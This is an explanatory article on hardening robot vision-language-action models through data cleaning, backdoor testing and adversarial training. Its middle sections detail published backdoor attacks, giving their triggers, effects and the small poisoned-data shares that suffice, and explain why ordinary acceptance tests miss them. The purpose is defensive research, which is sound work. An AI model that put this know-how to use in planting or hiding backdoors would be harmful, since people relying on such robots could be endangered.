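# Hardening a robot's model before deployment: data cleaning, adversarial training, backdoor detection and unlearning

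## How a robot's model works and how harmful behaviour gets into it

A robot's policy is the software that chooses its next movement from camera and other sensor data. Engineers used to assemble policies from separate modules, such as one to recognise objects and another to plan a path. Many newer robots instead use a single trained network called a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and outputs movements directly. Developers make a VLA by taking a model that already relates pictures to text and training it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, usually with a person controlling it.

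The behaviour of a vision-language-action (VLA) model comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from written rules that a developer could check for dangerous ones. A developer who wants to release a safe model therefore has to work on the training data and the weights. This work, called hardening, includes cleaning the demonstrations, training on inputs chosen to cause errors, testing for hidden behaviours, changing the weights to remove any that are found, and checking that they are gone. Which of these steps helps depends on how the harmful behaviour got into the model.

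### From camera image to arm movement

OpenVLA is a convenient model to examine because its weights and training code are public. A group from Stanford, UC Berkeley and several other institutions released it in 2024. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) calls it the first fully open VLA with 7 billion parameters. Newer models outperform it, but much of the research on attacks and defences still uses OpenVLA or its faster successor, OpenVLA-OFT.

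As *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the design, the camera image, at 224 by 224 pixels, goes first to a visual encoder of about 600 million parameters. The encoder treats the image as a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It does this with two networks side by side, SigLIP, which captures more about what an object is, and DINOv2, which keeps more detail about where things are, and it joins their outputs patch by patch. A small two-layer network, the projector, converts the result into the format in which a language model receives words. Then comes the language backbone, Llama 2. It takes the converted patches and the instruction as one sequence and predicts what follows, one token at a time, much as it would continue a sentence. (A token is normally a word or a piece of one.)

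Here the predicted tokens stand for movements. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation and one for the gripper. For each number, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, each with its own token. For example, if sideways movements ranged from −2 to +2 centimetres, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. Llama's vocabulary had only 100 free slots, so the developers overwrote its 256 least used tokens. Software turns the seven tokens back into numbers, the arm makes that small movement, and the camera takes a new picture. The loop runs about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

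Flow-based policies such as the one in *π0.5* (2025) keep a vision-language backbone but generate movements with a smaller network, called the action expert. This network starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into continuous values. According to the summary in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), each prediction produces a sequence of 50 actions, while OpenVLA produces one action at a time.

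### Learning by imitation

All of these models learn by imitation. During training the network receives what the camera recorded at some moment of a demonstration and predicts an action; the training software compares the prediction with what the demonstrator did and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, state the objective for a whole series of tasks. For a single task it comes down to choosing the policy π that minimises

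E [ Σₜ L( π(oₜ), aₜ ) ]

where oₜ is everything the robot has observed up to step t, aₜ is the demonstrator's action at that step, L is a penalty for the mismatch, and the average E runs over the demonstrations. The formula has no term for whether the action was safe. If a demonstrator swings the arm close to someone's face, the policy with the lowest penalty swings it just as close.

The average also covers only situations that came up in the demonstrations. Small errors can take the robot outside those situations because each action changes the scene it sees next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre to the left, the camera may show a view that no demonstrator ever had, which makes the next prediction less reliable and can increase the drift. If each step carried a 1 percent chance of a slip that ruins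 the task, only about 13 percent of attempts would succeed over 200 steps. This estimate is too pessimistic in ignoring that real policies recover from many slips, but it also treats slips as independent, when in practice one makes the next more likely. An attacker may therefore need only a brief disturbance at the right moment to make the robot fail.

### Four sources of harm

One source of harmful behaviour is careless or unsafe demonstrations. OpenVLA's developers trained it on 970,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a community collection of more than 70 robot datasets with over 2 million recordings. They stated two aims for curating the data, a consistent format and a balanced mix of robots, tasks and scenes. Neither aim involves checking whether the recorded behaviour was safe. Developers can address this by cleaning the demonstrations before training. If they find the problem later,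 they can fall back on unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen behaviour.

Poisoned demonstrations are ones that someone has deliberately tampered with. The usual aim is a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, assume an attacker who can only add recordings to a public dataset and wait for others to train on it. The model's design offers little protection. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) points out that OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 generate actions in quite different ways, yet all four depend on demonstrations. Data cleaning is again the first defence, but there may be very few altered recordings to find, so developers also have to test the finished policy. Xu, Li and colleagues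 (2025), in *DropVLA*, planted a backdoor that worked in nearly 99 percent of simulated trials by altering only one or two recordings (0.31 percent of 432 demonstrations).

A developer with clean data can still start from a compromised model, because few teams train a VLA from scratch. Most download weights or pay an outside company to do the training. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes that the attacker controls the training run, as such a company would. In *FlipVLA* (2026), the attacker plants the backdoor by flipping selected bits in the finished weights, without touching the data or the training, so inspecting demonstrations would not reveal it. The remaining defence is to test the downloaded policy for backdoors and remove any that are found, either by purification (changing the weights so that the trigger stops working) or by unlearning.

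A robot's model can be fragile even if nobody tampered with it before release. *AttackVLA* (2025) distinguishes backdoors, which attackers plant in advance, from adversarial attacks, which use altered inputs to mislead an honestly trained model while it is running. For example, a printed patch in the camera's view can make the model fail. Since there is no planted behaviour to remove, developers address this weakness with adversarial training, in which they train the model on inputs altered, within a set limit, to cause the largest error.

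A developer may not know which of these caused a failure. A robot that drops a glass could have learned from a clumsy demonstrator, have a backdoor, or have been misled by an unusual reflection.

### LIBERO and the two success rates

Most of the evidence on hardening comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions to move household objects. Liu and colleagues built it for a different purpose, to study robots that learn one task after another. Three suites of ten tasks vary one thing at a time. LIBERO-Spatial varies the position of a bowl, LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up, and LIBERO-Goal varies what the robot must do with the same objects. Another hundred tasks mix all of these variations, and the ten longest form a suite that papers call LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. Every task comes with 50 demonstrations by human operators.

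LIBERO's simulator checks conditions on the objects, such as whether the drawer is open or the bowl is on the plate. When all the conditions hold, the rollout (one complete run of the policy on a task) ends and counts as a success. The conditions in these examples describe only where things end up, so an arm that knocks over a cup on its way could still pass. LIBERO therefore measures competence better than it measures careful behaviour.

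Researchers report two figures for a policy with a backdoor. The clean success rate is the share of rollouts without a trigger in which the robot completes its task. The attack success rate is the share of rollouts with a trigger in which the attacker achieves their goal. Attackers have different goals, and papers compute the attack success rate in different ways, so the same percentage may mean very different things in two papers.

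### Three published backdoors

The *BadVLA* backdoor makes the task fail when a small visual patch appears in the camera image. The arm starts normally, then strays from its path, and the errors accumulate until it misses the grasp. Across four LIBERO suites, the backdoored OpenVLA model had success rates of 95.0 to 96.7 percent without the patch, compared with 95.0 to 98.3 percent for the untampered model. With the patch, its success rate was zero on all four suites.

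The paper nonetheless reports attack success rates of 96.6 to 100 percent because its formula multiplies the loss of success under the trigger by the share of clean success that the backdoored model retains. On LIBERO-10, the robot never finished the task when the trigger was present, but clean success fell from 96.7 to 95.0 percent, and 95.0 divided by 96.7 gives the published 98.2 percent. The missing 1.8 points therefore come from the drop in clean success.

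GoBA, a backdoor attack by Zhou and colleagues, makes a robot do a different task rather than just fail at its own. The trigger is a physical object, a box with a toxic-material label. When the box is in the scene, the arm ignores the instruction, picks up the box and puts it down on the right side of the table. Averaged over four suites, the arm completed this sequence in 97.0 percent of triggered rollouts on π0 but only 58.4 percent on OpenVLA. In most of the remaining OpenVLA rollouts, the gripper touched the box but failed to grasp or place it. The user's own task still failed in at least 97.5 percent of triggered rollouts on every suite with both models. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies' success rates differed from those of the untampered policies by −0.3 to +5.2 percentage points, so they were mostly slightly better at their ordinary tasks.

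*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, applies the GoBA backdoor attack to a real robot arm running π0.5. The instruction is to put a carrot in a pot, but when the trigger, an aubergine, is on the table, the arm picks up a knife and moves it towards the middle of the workspace.

DropVLA has the narrowest aim of the three. The word "carefully" in the instruction, together with a red dot in the corner of the image, makes the gripper open and drop whatever it is holding. Xu and colleagues count the attack as successful if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing. With 5 percent of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded in 100 percent of triggered rollouts, and without the trigger the poisoned policy completed its tasks 99 percent as often as an unpoisoned one. The attack still succeeded every time without the word, but in only 1 percent of rollouts without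 the dot. On a real arm, with a blue cube as the trigger, it succeeded in 20 percent of 200 trials. Xu and colleagues link the lower rate to the cube's shifting position in the image as the arm and camera move.

These papers use different models and measures, so the most useful comparison comes from *TMT*. It runs all three backdoors on OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO-10 and, for each one, measures whether the robot completes the user's task.

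| Backdoor | Trigger | Effect | Task success without trigger | Task success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch | Task fails | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| GoBA | "Toxic" box | Robot handles the box instead | 95.0% | 0.4% |
| DropVLA | "Carefully" plus red dot | Gripper opens | 94.0% | 0.0% |

### Why ordinary tests miss them

Suppose a company downloads a policy and puts it through an acceptance test on LIBERO-Object. The policy happens to be one from *BadVLA* with a red stick as its trigger. It completes 100 percent of the clean rollouts, slightly better than the 96.7 percent of the untampered model, and the company approves it. Now somebody lays a red stick in the scene and changes nothing else. Success drops to 0 percent. The stick is not simply in the way, since the untampered model still scores 96.7 percent with it there. (The percentages in that comparison are all multiples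 of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 rollouts per condition.)

More testing of the same kind would not have helped. Six thousand clean rollouts measure the clean success rate more precisely than sixty, but the attacker has taken care to preserve that rate. Ordinary failures also help hide the backdoor. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, untampered OpenVLA completed only 53.7 percent of rollouts on LIBERO-Long, so if a trigger appeared by chance in a test, the resulting failure would be hard to distinguish from the others.

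Testers can include likely triggers in their tests, but they can't list every possible one. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, distinguishes triggers made of words, pixels, physical objects and robot states. A robot-state trigger need not be visible. In *State Backdoor* (2026), it is a particular starting position of the robot. Even a tester who guesses the right trigger can put it in the wrong place and pass a backdoored policy as safe. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of their backdoor with the red dot as the only trigger, and attack success fell from 99.5 to 0.5 percent when they moved the dot from the corner of the image to the centre.

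Even if a tester happened to place the GoBA box in a scene, LIBERO's success check would record only that the soup never reached the basket. Someone would have to watch the rollout to notice that the arm had reached for the box.

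## Cleaning the demonstrations before training

Tests of a finished policy can miss a backdoor, so developers have good reason to check the demonstrations before training. A bad recording is still a separate file then, and they can delete it before training spreads its effect over billions of weights.

Developers clean demonstrations in five steps: they record where each one came from, remove those that are corrupt or mislabelled, score the rest, inspect those with suspect scores, and retrain the policy to see whether the cleaning helped. Most of the research is on scoring, and it aims to make robots succeed more often, which does not necessarily make them safer.

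### Provenance and basic checks

Records of origin matter most when strangers contribute the data. One collection from users of LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, held 481 datasets with about 22,900 recordings. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, calculate that poisoning 1 percent of it would take about 230 recordings. An attacker could make these by editing existing recordings, without owning a robot.

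A useful record of a demonstration includes the contributor, the robot, the date, a checksum that reveals later changes to the file, and a list of the policies trained on it. A developer who finds one bad recording can then check everything else from the same contributor and identify which policies need retraining. *RoboLineage* (2026) addresses this kind of record-keeping across successive versions of a policy. These records don't show whether a demonstration is harmless, so its content needs checking too.

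Simple software can find frozen cameras, missing frames and joint readings that no arm could produce. It would probably also have caught Bühler and Schutera's poisoned recordings. Each recording repeats a single camera image and commands one fixed joint position throughout, and its instruction begins with the odd word "!Imperio".

Wrong labels are harder to find because the recording itself may be flawless, as when the instruction names the bowl but the arm picks up the cup. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) deals with this kind of error. Checking for mismatches could also help against some attacks. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, the poisoned demonstrations keep the original instruction while the arm carries out a different task.

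### Scores computed from the recordings alone

The cheapest scores need no robot and no trained policy. One of them, DemInf, comes from Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*. It favours demonstrations in which the situation largely determines what the robot does. The measure is the mutual information between states S (what the robot observes) and actions A:

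I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A), the entropy of the actions, measures how varied they are overall. H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. Good data therefore contain many different actions, each predictable from the state. Without the first term, demonstrations in which the robot always repeated the same action would get an excellent score.

To estimate this from a few hundred demonstrations, the method first compresses each state and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers. For every moment in the recordings, it then finds the distance to the k-th closest other moment, where two moments count as close only if both their states and their actions are close. Finally it counts how many moments have a state within that distance (nₛ) and how many have an action within it (nₐ). Apart from constants, the moment contributes

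−ψ(nₛ + 1) − ψ(nₐ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. Suppose the gripper is hovering above a can. If every demonstrator lowers it at that point, the closest states also have matching actions, so nₛ stays near k. If half of them swing it sideways instead, the search passes over many similar states with the wrong action before it finds k matches. That raises nₛ and lowers the score.

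A demonstration's score is the average of the scores of its moments, and developers discard the demonstrations with the lowest scores. Hejna and colleagues advise against deleting single moments by score, because the moment when the gripper closes is harder to predict than free movement towards an object, but a policy needs it.

SCIZOR does delete single moments, but it looks for lack of progress instead of unpredictability. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, train a network to look at two frames from a demonstration and estimate how much time normally passes between them. The method applies this network to two-second clips and computes

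V = T − Tₚ

where T is the actual length of the clip and Tₚ the estimate. If the arm fumbles for two seconds and gets only as far as it usually does in half a second, V is 1.5. The software spreads each clip's score over its moments and lets earlier scores carry over with declining weight. It then averages each moment's result with the mean of the whole demonstration, so a clumsy operator's recordings lose more material. A separate step removes near-duplicates, clips in which both the images and the movements closely match another clip.

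Zhang and colleagues looked through 200 of the demonstrations the method had flagged and found mostly slow motion, failed grasps and pauses. The method assumes that most of the data are good and that tasks advance steadily, so stirring a pot would look like a lack of progress.

### Scores based on the policy's own rollouts

A demonstration can look fine to a person and still be hard for a robot to copy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had to pick a strawberry out of a cluttered platter. Some demonstrators approached from above and some from the side. All succeeded, but the policy did badly when it approached from above.

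Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses the policy's own attempts to find such cases. Developers train a policy on all the demonstrations and save it at several points during training. They run each saved version and note which rollouts succeed. They then train a very small classifier q to estimate, from the state at a single moment, whether the rollout will succeed. They pick the version of the classifier that does best on rollouts from the last saved policy, because one fitted to a single set of rollouts might not carry over to the demonstrations. A demonstration with T moments gets the average

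q̄ = (1/T) Σₜ q(success | sₜ)

and developers keep it only if q̄ is above the classifier's average over the rollouts used to train it. Ten rollouts from each of the earlier versions, with 50 from the last for checking, were nearly as good as a hundred from each. The method needs both successes and failures, however, so it has nothing to work with if the policy always fails.

CUPID goes further and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to success or failure. The obvious way to measure this would be to retrain the policy without the demonstration and compare, but with 300 demonstrations that would mean 300 training runs. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead use influence functions, which estimate the effect of such a change from a single trained policy. Developers run the policy m times and give each rollout a return R of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The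 influence of a demonstration ξ is then

Ψ(ξ) = (1/m) Σᵢ (Rᵢ / T) Σ Σ g((s′, a′), (s, a))

where T is the number of steps and the two inner sums run over every step (s′, a′) of rollout i and every step (s, a) of the demonstration. The function g estimates how much more likely the policy became to take action a′ in state s′ because the demonstration showed action a in state s:

g = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

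Here ∇ℓ(s, a) describes how the training penalty on the demonstrated step changes with the weights, and ∇log π(a′ | s′) describes how the log-probability of the action the robot took changes with them. C is the matrix of second derivatives of the overall training penalty, which accounts for the influence of all the other demonstrations on the same weights. A demonstration that mainly encouraged actions in failed rollouts has a negative Ψ. Removing it from a set of n demonstrations should change the expected return by about −Ψ/n, which is a gain because Ψ is negative.

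The estimate is rough. For the diffusion policies in most of their experiments, Agia and colleagues had to replace the action probability with an easier-to-compute stand-in, and they compressed the gradients to 4,000 numbers. They argue that developers only need to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. The ranking settled after 25 to 100 rollouts on the three simulated tasks they examined. Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy.

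In one CUPID experiment, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, most horizontal pulls happened to be in front of a white background. The policy learned to rely on this cue and often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if another book lay on top, which made the upper book fall. A backdoor trigger works in much the same way, except that someone plants the misleading cue on purpose. CUPID identified the demonstrations responsible, and success rose from 44 to 84 percent. It could do this because every test rollout had a white background, so the failures occurred during testing and could be traced.

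### How much the filters remove and how much they help

Several of these experiments use RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks with demonstrations by operators of varying skill. The table gives results for which both the share of data removed and the change in success are known.

| Method | Tasks | Share of data removed | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemInf | Four tasks on real robots | 50% | Better on three, slightly worse on one |
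| SCIZOR | RoboMimic, two tasks | 29.6% | +5.4 points |
| SCIZOR | Two simulated tasks, policy trained on Open X-Embodiment | 15.8% | +8.1 points |
| SCIZOR | Eight tasks on a real robot | 7.9% | +32.9 points |
| Demo-SCORE | Simulated square peg, six data mixtures | 16–67% | 79.9% to 94.4% |
| CUPID | Real bookshelf task | 50% | 44% to 84% |

These rows cannot be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and policies differ. The real-robot tests were also small, with 25 rollouts per policy for CUPID and 10 or 15 for DemInf. Zhang and colleagues chose SCIZOR's thresholds on RoboMimic and the Open X-Embodiment data, which may inflate two of its three results, but not the largest.

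A fair test also needs a policy trained on a random selection of the same size, to separate the effect of better data from the effect of less data. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison, and their filter beat random removal by 16.1 points on average. DemInf lowered performance on only one task, putting a pen in a cup. On that task, a policy trained on the selected half of the demonstrations did far better than one trained on a random half, but slightly worse than one trained on the full set. Hejna and colleagues suspect that even poor demonstrations helped the policy learn to interpret its camera images on this harder task.

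Researchers disagree about what a good demonstration is. On RoboMimic, DemInf kept the demonstrations that human experts rated highest, yet policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. The two methods gave different results on a real task in which the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrators slid the bin and the rest lifted it into place. Agia and colleagues then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. CUPID shifted the data towards lifting, and the success rate rose to 84 to 88 percent. DemInf rated the more varied lifting demonstrations lower, and the policy kept sliding the bin. If developers can run the rollouts, scores based on outcomes seem better, though DemInf remains useful where running a half-trained policy is expensive or dangerous.

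Most of these experiments used small policies trained for one task. *ATHENA* (2026) describes CUPID and similar methods as hard to scale to VLAs with billions of weights and many tasks, and proposes a faster influence function for them. *RoboDrop* (2026) also works on VLAs and selects data with compatible gradients. Agia and colleagues used less compute by choosing demonstrations with a small policy and then training π0, a much larger model, on the selection. This also improved π0, so the larger model had not learned to ignore bad demonstrations by itself.

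None of the four scores measures harm, so a quick but reckless demonstration would do well on all of them. CUPID could in principle be adapted to catch such demonstrations because its formula works with any return, but this is untested. A developer could set R to −1 whenever the arm comes too close to a person, and the demonstrations that encouraged this would then get the lowest scores.

### Poisoned demonstrations

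Quality scores are meant to identify poor demonstrations, so they may miss a poisoned one in which the robot moves competently. For the backdoor introduced in *AttackVLA*, the attacker replaced the original movements with a sequence from the benchmark's own demonstrations, which would look as competent as the rest. The experiments with DemInf, SCIZOR, Demo-SCORE and CUPID used unpoisoned demonstrations of mixed quality. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of any quality filter against a robot backdoor.

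We can therefore only infer how well the filters would do. Demo-SCORE and CUPID learn from rollouts, and a backdoor has no effect in a rollout without its trigger. The two filters would have no failure to trace unless the developer already had the trigger or came across it by luck. SCIZOR would keep a poisoned demonstration that makes steady progress, even towards the attacker's goal.

DemInf has a better chance of catching poisoned demonstrations when the compressed state loses a small trigger, because the poisoned movement then looks like an unpredictable reaction to an ordinary scene, which lowers the score. But Hejna and colleagues warn that their method can favour long pauses because a motionless robot is easy to predict, and the recordings that Bühler and Schutera poisoned consist entirely of such pauses.

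Filters designed specifically for poison are older and come from image classification. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry start from the observation that a poisoned class contains two kinds of image, such as real dogs and aeroplanes that carry a trigger and the label "dog". They train a classifier on all the data and record the internal features rᵢ of every image with the same label. They then find the direction v in which these features vary most and compute

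scoreᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where r̄ is the average. Poisoned images tend to lie far out along v, so the defender removes the highest scores and retrains. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) proposes to split the features of each class into two groups and to treat an unusually small or distinct group as suspect.

Neither method transfers easily to robots, because a demonstration has no label like "dog" and consists of hundreds of continuous movements. Developers could group moments from the demonstrations by task or type of movement, but a handful of poisoned demonstrations might be too few to stand out.

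The closest evidence from robots is mixed. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal features of backdoored policies and found that the parts of an image showing the trigger form a compact cluster right next to the clean ones. The compactness makes the trigger easier for a clustering method to detect, but the closeness to normal data makes it easy to miss. They use this finding to erase triggers from camera images while the robot is running. Their system compares new images with a sample of successful runs assumed to be clean, which someone filtering an untrusted dataset may not have.

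### A filter that catches 90 percent

Suppose a developer has 10,000 demonstrations, 100 of which are poisoned, and a filter that catches 90 percent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones. These rates are hypothetical, since no one has measured them for robot data. The filter flags 585 demonstrations, 90 poisoned and 495 clean, and misses the other 10 poisoned ones.

The false alarms are tolerable. Only about one in six or seven flagged demonstrations is poisoned, but a person could watch all 585 in under two and a half hours if each lasted 15 seconds, the length Bühler and Schutera used. The developer could also delete all the flagged demonstrations and lose 5 percent of the clean data, less than any quality filter in the table removed.

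The main difficulty is the 10 poisoned demonstrations that were not flagged. If the developer deletes everything flagged, they make up 0.11 percent of the 9,415 left. The smallest poisoned share reported to have an effect is 0.31 percent, about three times as large. The simulated DropVLA attack used that share, and Bühler and Schutera used it on a real arm by adding one poisoned recording to 320 clean ones.

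In the real-arm test, the task was to put a Lego brick on a black square, and the trigger was a word in the instruction. Even the unpoisoned policy did worse when the word was present, succeeding in 27.8 percent of rollouts compared with about 50 percent without it. With one poisoned recording, triggered success fell to 6.7 percent, but the arm still moved roughly as if attempting the task. It took three poisoned recordings, or 0.93 percent, for the arm to lock into the attacker's chosen position and fail every time. Bühler and Schutera trained only one policy for each condition, so part of the difference between one and three recordings may be chance.

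Poisoning a larger share of the data is not always enough for the attacker either. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, two earlier attacks that poisoned 1 percent of the data made the robot complete the attacker's whole task in only 8 to 18 percent of triggered rollouts, averaged over tasks for each model. The paper's own method reached 75 to 80 percent, but its attacker also controls the training. Disabling a robot seems to take much less poisoned data than redirecting it.

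The filtered dataset has a smaller share of poisoned recordings than any dataset known to have produced a backdoor, but its 10 poisoned recordings are still more than the one to three that were enough in the small datasets. Which comparison is right depends on whether the amount of poison an attacker needs grows with the dataset. In language models it barely seems to. Bühler and Schutera cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned samples were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. It is unknown whether this holds for robots, and until someone tests it, a developer should not treat a poisoned share of 0.11 percent as safe.

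### Filtering compared with unlearning in language models

Even imperfect filtering may work better than training on everything and removing the bad behaviour afterwards. The best evidence for this comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

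This result supports filtering first, but it may not carry over fully to robots. A filter can recognise text about dangerous biology by its subject, but a poisoned demonstration may look like an ordinary recording of an arm picking up a box. A few missed demonstrations may also be enough to implant a backdoor, whereas a few missed documents may add little to a language model's knowledge. Most robot developers start from weights that someone else has trained, so they can filter only the data they add.

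## Training on worst-case inputs

Clean demonstrations don't prepare a policy for images that differ from the recorded ones, such as those showing a printed patch or an unusual lamp. Adversarial training can make a policy much more robust, but mostly against the kinds of disturbance used in training, and it doesn't reliably remove backdoors.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training puts a search for the worst input inside the average penalty that imitation learning minimises:

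min over π of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( π(o + δ), a ) ]

where o and a are the observation and the demonstrated action, as before, and δ is the alteration. The limit ε caps how far the search may change any single input value. For example, a limit of 8/255 on an image lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 levels, which people hardly notice. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful alteration for the current policy, and the outer minimisation adjusts the policy to withstand it.

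The demonstrated action a is the same for every perturbation δ. This makes sense for a speck of dust on the lens, which doesn't change what the arm should do, but not if someone has moved the cup.

### Projected gradient descent

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network. Developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent, which, despite its name, climbs towards a higher loss. After choosing a limit ε and a step size α, they run this loop:

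1. Start from the recorded image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each input value, and move each value by α in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε from the original. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the policy's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

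Steps 2 and 3 amount to

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε )

A policy with only three inputs shows what the search is looking for. Suppose its action is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and the limit is 0.01 per input. The largest increase comes from raising the first and third inputs and lowering the second:

0.01 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.035

Inputs of (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) give an action of 1.000, and the altered inputs (0.51, 0.19, 0.41) give 1.035, a shift of 0.035. Raising all three inputs by 0.01 would have shifted the action by only 0.015.

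A shift of 0.035 is small, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If a linear policy gave them all weights of the same size, the worst alteration would move the action about 390 times as far as typical random noise of the same strength, because random changes largely cancel out. This is why a policy can handle a grainy picture and still fail on an alteration nobody can see.

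If L is the absolute error, the linear policy's worst-case penalty is the ordinary error plus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so adversarial training favours smaller weights. Smaller weights make the policy less sensitive to interference, but also to real changes in the scene that it should react to.

One gradient step is enough to find the worst alteration for a linear policy. In a neural network, the gradient changes with the input, so the search needs several steps and may still stop at a local maximum of the loss instead of the highest one. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) that this kind of search gives no true worst-case guarantee. Other methods provide one by calculating an upper bound on the loss over all permitted inputs, but they are hard to scale to large networks.

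### What the search costs

In ordinary training, each update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Adversarial training adds attack steps, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. With ten attack steps, an update takes eleven pairs of passes instead of one, so a two-day training run would last about three weeks. This estimate is approximate because an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights, while many methods add another pass on the unaltered image.

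Developers can save time by taking fewer steps in the search for worst-case inputs, but they risk training against weak attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The search happens only during training, so it doesn't slow the finished policy.

### Disturbed images, instructions and movements

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this approach on VLAs in *RobustVLA*, measuring success under 17 kinds of disturbance. Five affected the robot's actions, such as a constant offset from worn motors, and six affected the camera image, such as dead pixels or rotation. Three came from the surroundings: pushes on the arm, extra objects and different lighting. The last three reworded or garbled the instruction.

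Noise in the actions did the most damage. When the noise equaled 2.5 percent of the permitted range, π0's success rate fell to 52.4 percent, and at 5 percent the model failed completely. This fits how errors accumulate in imitation learning.

RobustVLA fine-tunes π0 on the sum of three losses:

L(o, a) + max over δ of L(o, a + δ) + max over η of L(ω(o) + η, a)

The first term is π0's ordinary loss, which helps preserve its normal performance. The second adds worst-case noise δ to the demonstrated action, up to 0.03, or 1.5 percent of the range. The third applies a disturbance ω to the image or instruction and adds worst-case pixel noise η of up to 8/255, while the correct action stays the same. Each search for worst-case noise takes three steps. By the count above, an update takes roughly seven to nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, depending on whether the software reuses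 the last attack pass.

The software also has to decide which disturbance ω to practise next. It picks the one with the highest value of

rᵢ + √( log n / nᵢ )

where rᵢ is how much disturbance i has recently increased the loss, n is the number of updates so far, and nᵢ is how often the software has picked that disturbance. The first term favours harmful disturbances, and the second makes sure that the others still get a turn.

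Guo and colleagues trained for 30,000 updates with 32 samples each. They trained all the weights of the action expert, but in the vision-language part they froze the original weights and trained only small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters). They compared the result with unmodified π0, a version trained on randomly chosen input disturbances, and BYOVLA, which uses large external models to edit distracting details out of the camera image. The table gives success rates on LIBERO in percent, averaged within each group of disturbances.

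| Disturbance | π0 | Random disturbances | BYOVLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Actions (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 44.3 | 43.6 | 53.3 |
| Camera image (6) | 62.6 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8 | 67.2 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Instruction (3) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 81.8 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 76.6 |

Most of the gain is in handling disturbances to the camera image. With dead pixels, success rose from 20.8 to 93.8 percent, but training seems to have included many of these image disturbances. Pushes on the arm, which training did not include, are a harder test, and success there rose only from 37.1 to 40.8 percent.

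Without the action noise, the method's average over all 17 disturbances was 71.7 percent, and without the input disturbances it was 64.8 percent, barely above π0. The average fell to 69.3 percent when the software no longer chose disturbances by how much harm they did.

The method also raised OpenVLA's average success under disturbance from 34.4 to 47.6 percent. In that version, the action noise could shift a movement only into a neighbouring bin, so the altered target stayed close to the demonstrated one.

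Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on a real FR5 arm for four tasks, such as putting bread on a plate, with 25 demonstrations each. Without disturbances, every policy succeeded every time. The researchers then added a neon light and stray objects, altered the motor calibration, passed spoken instructions through speech recognition, and corrupted the camera images as in the simulation. Across 160 disturbed trials per method, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

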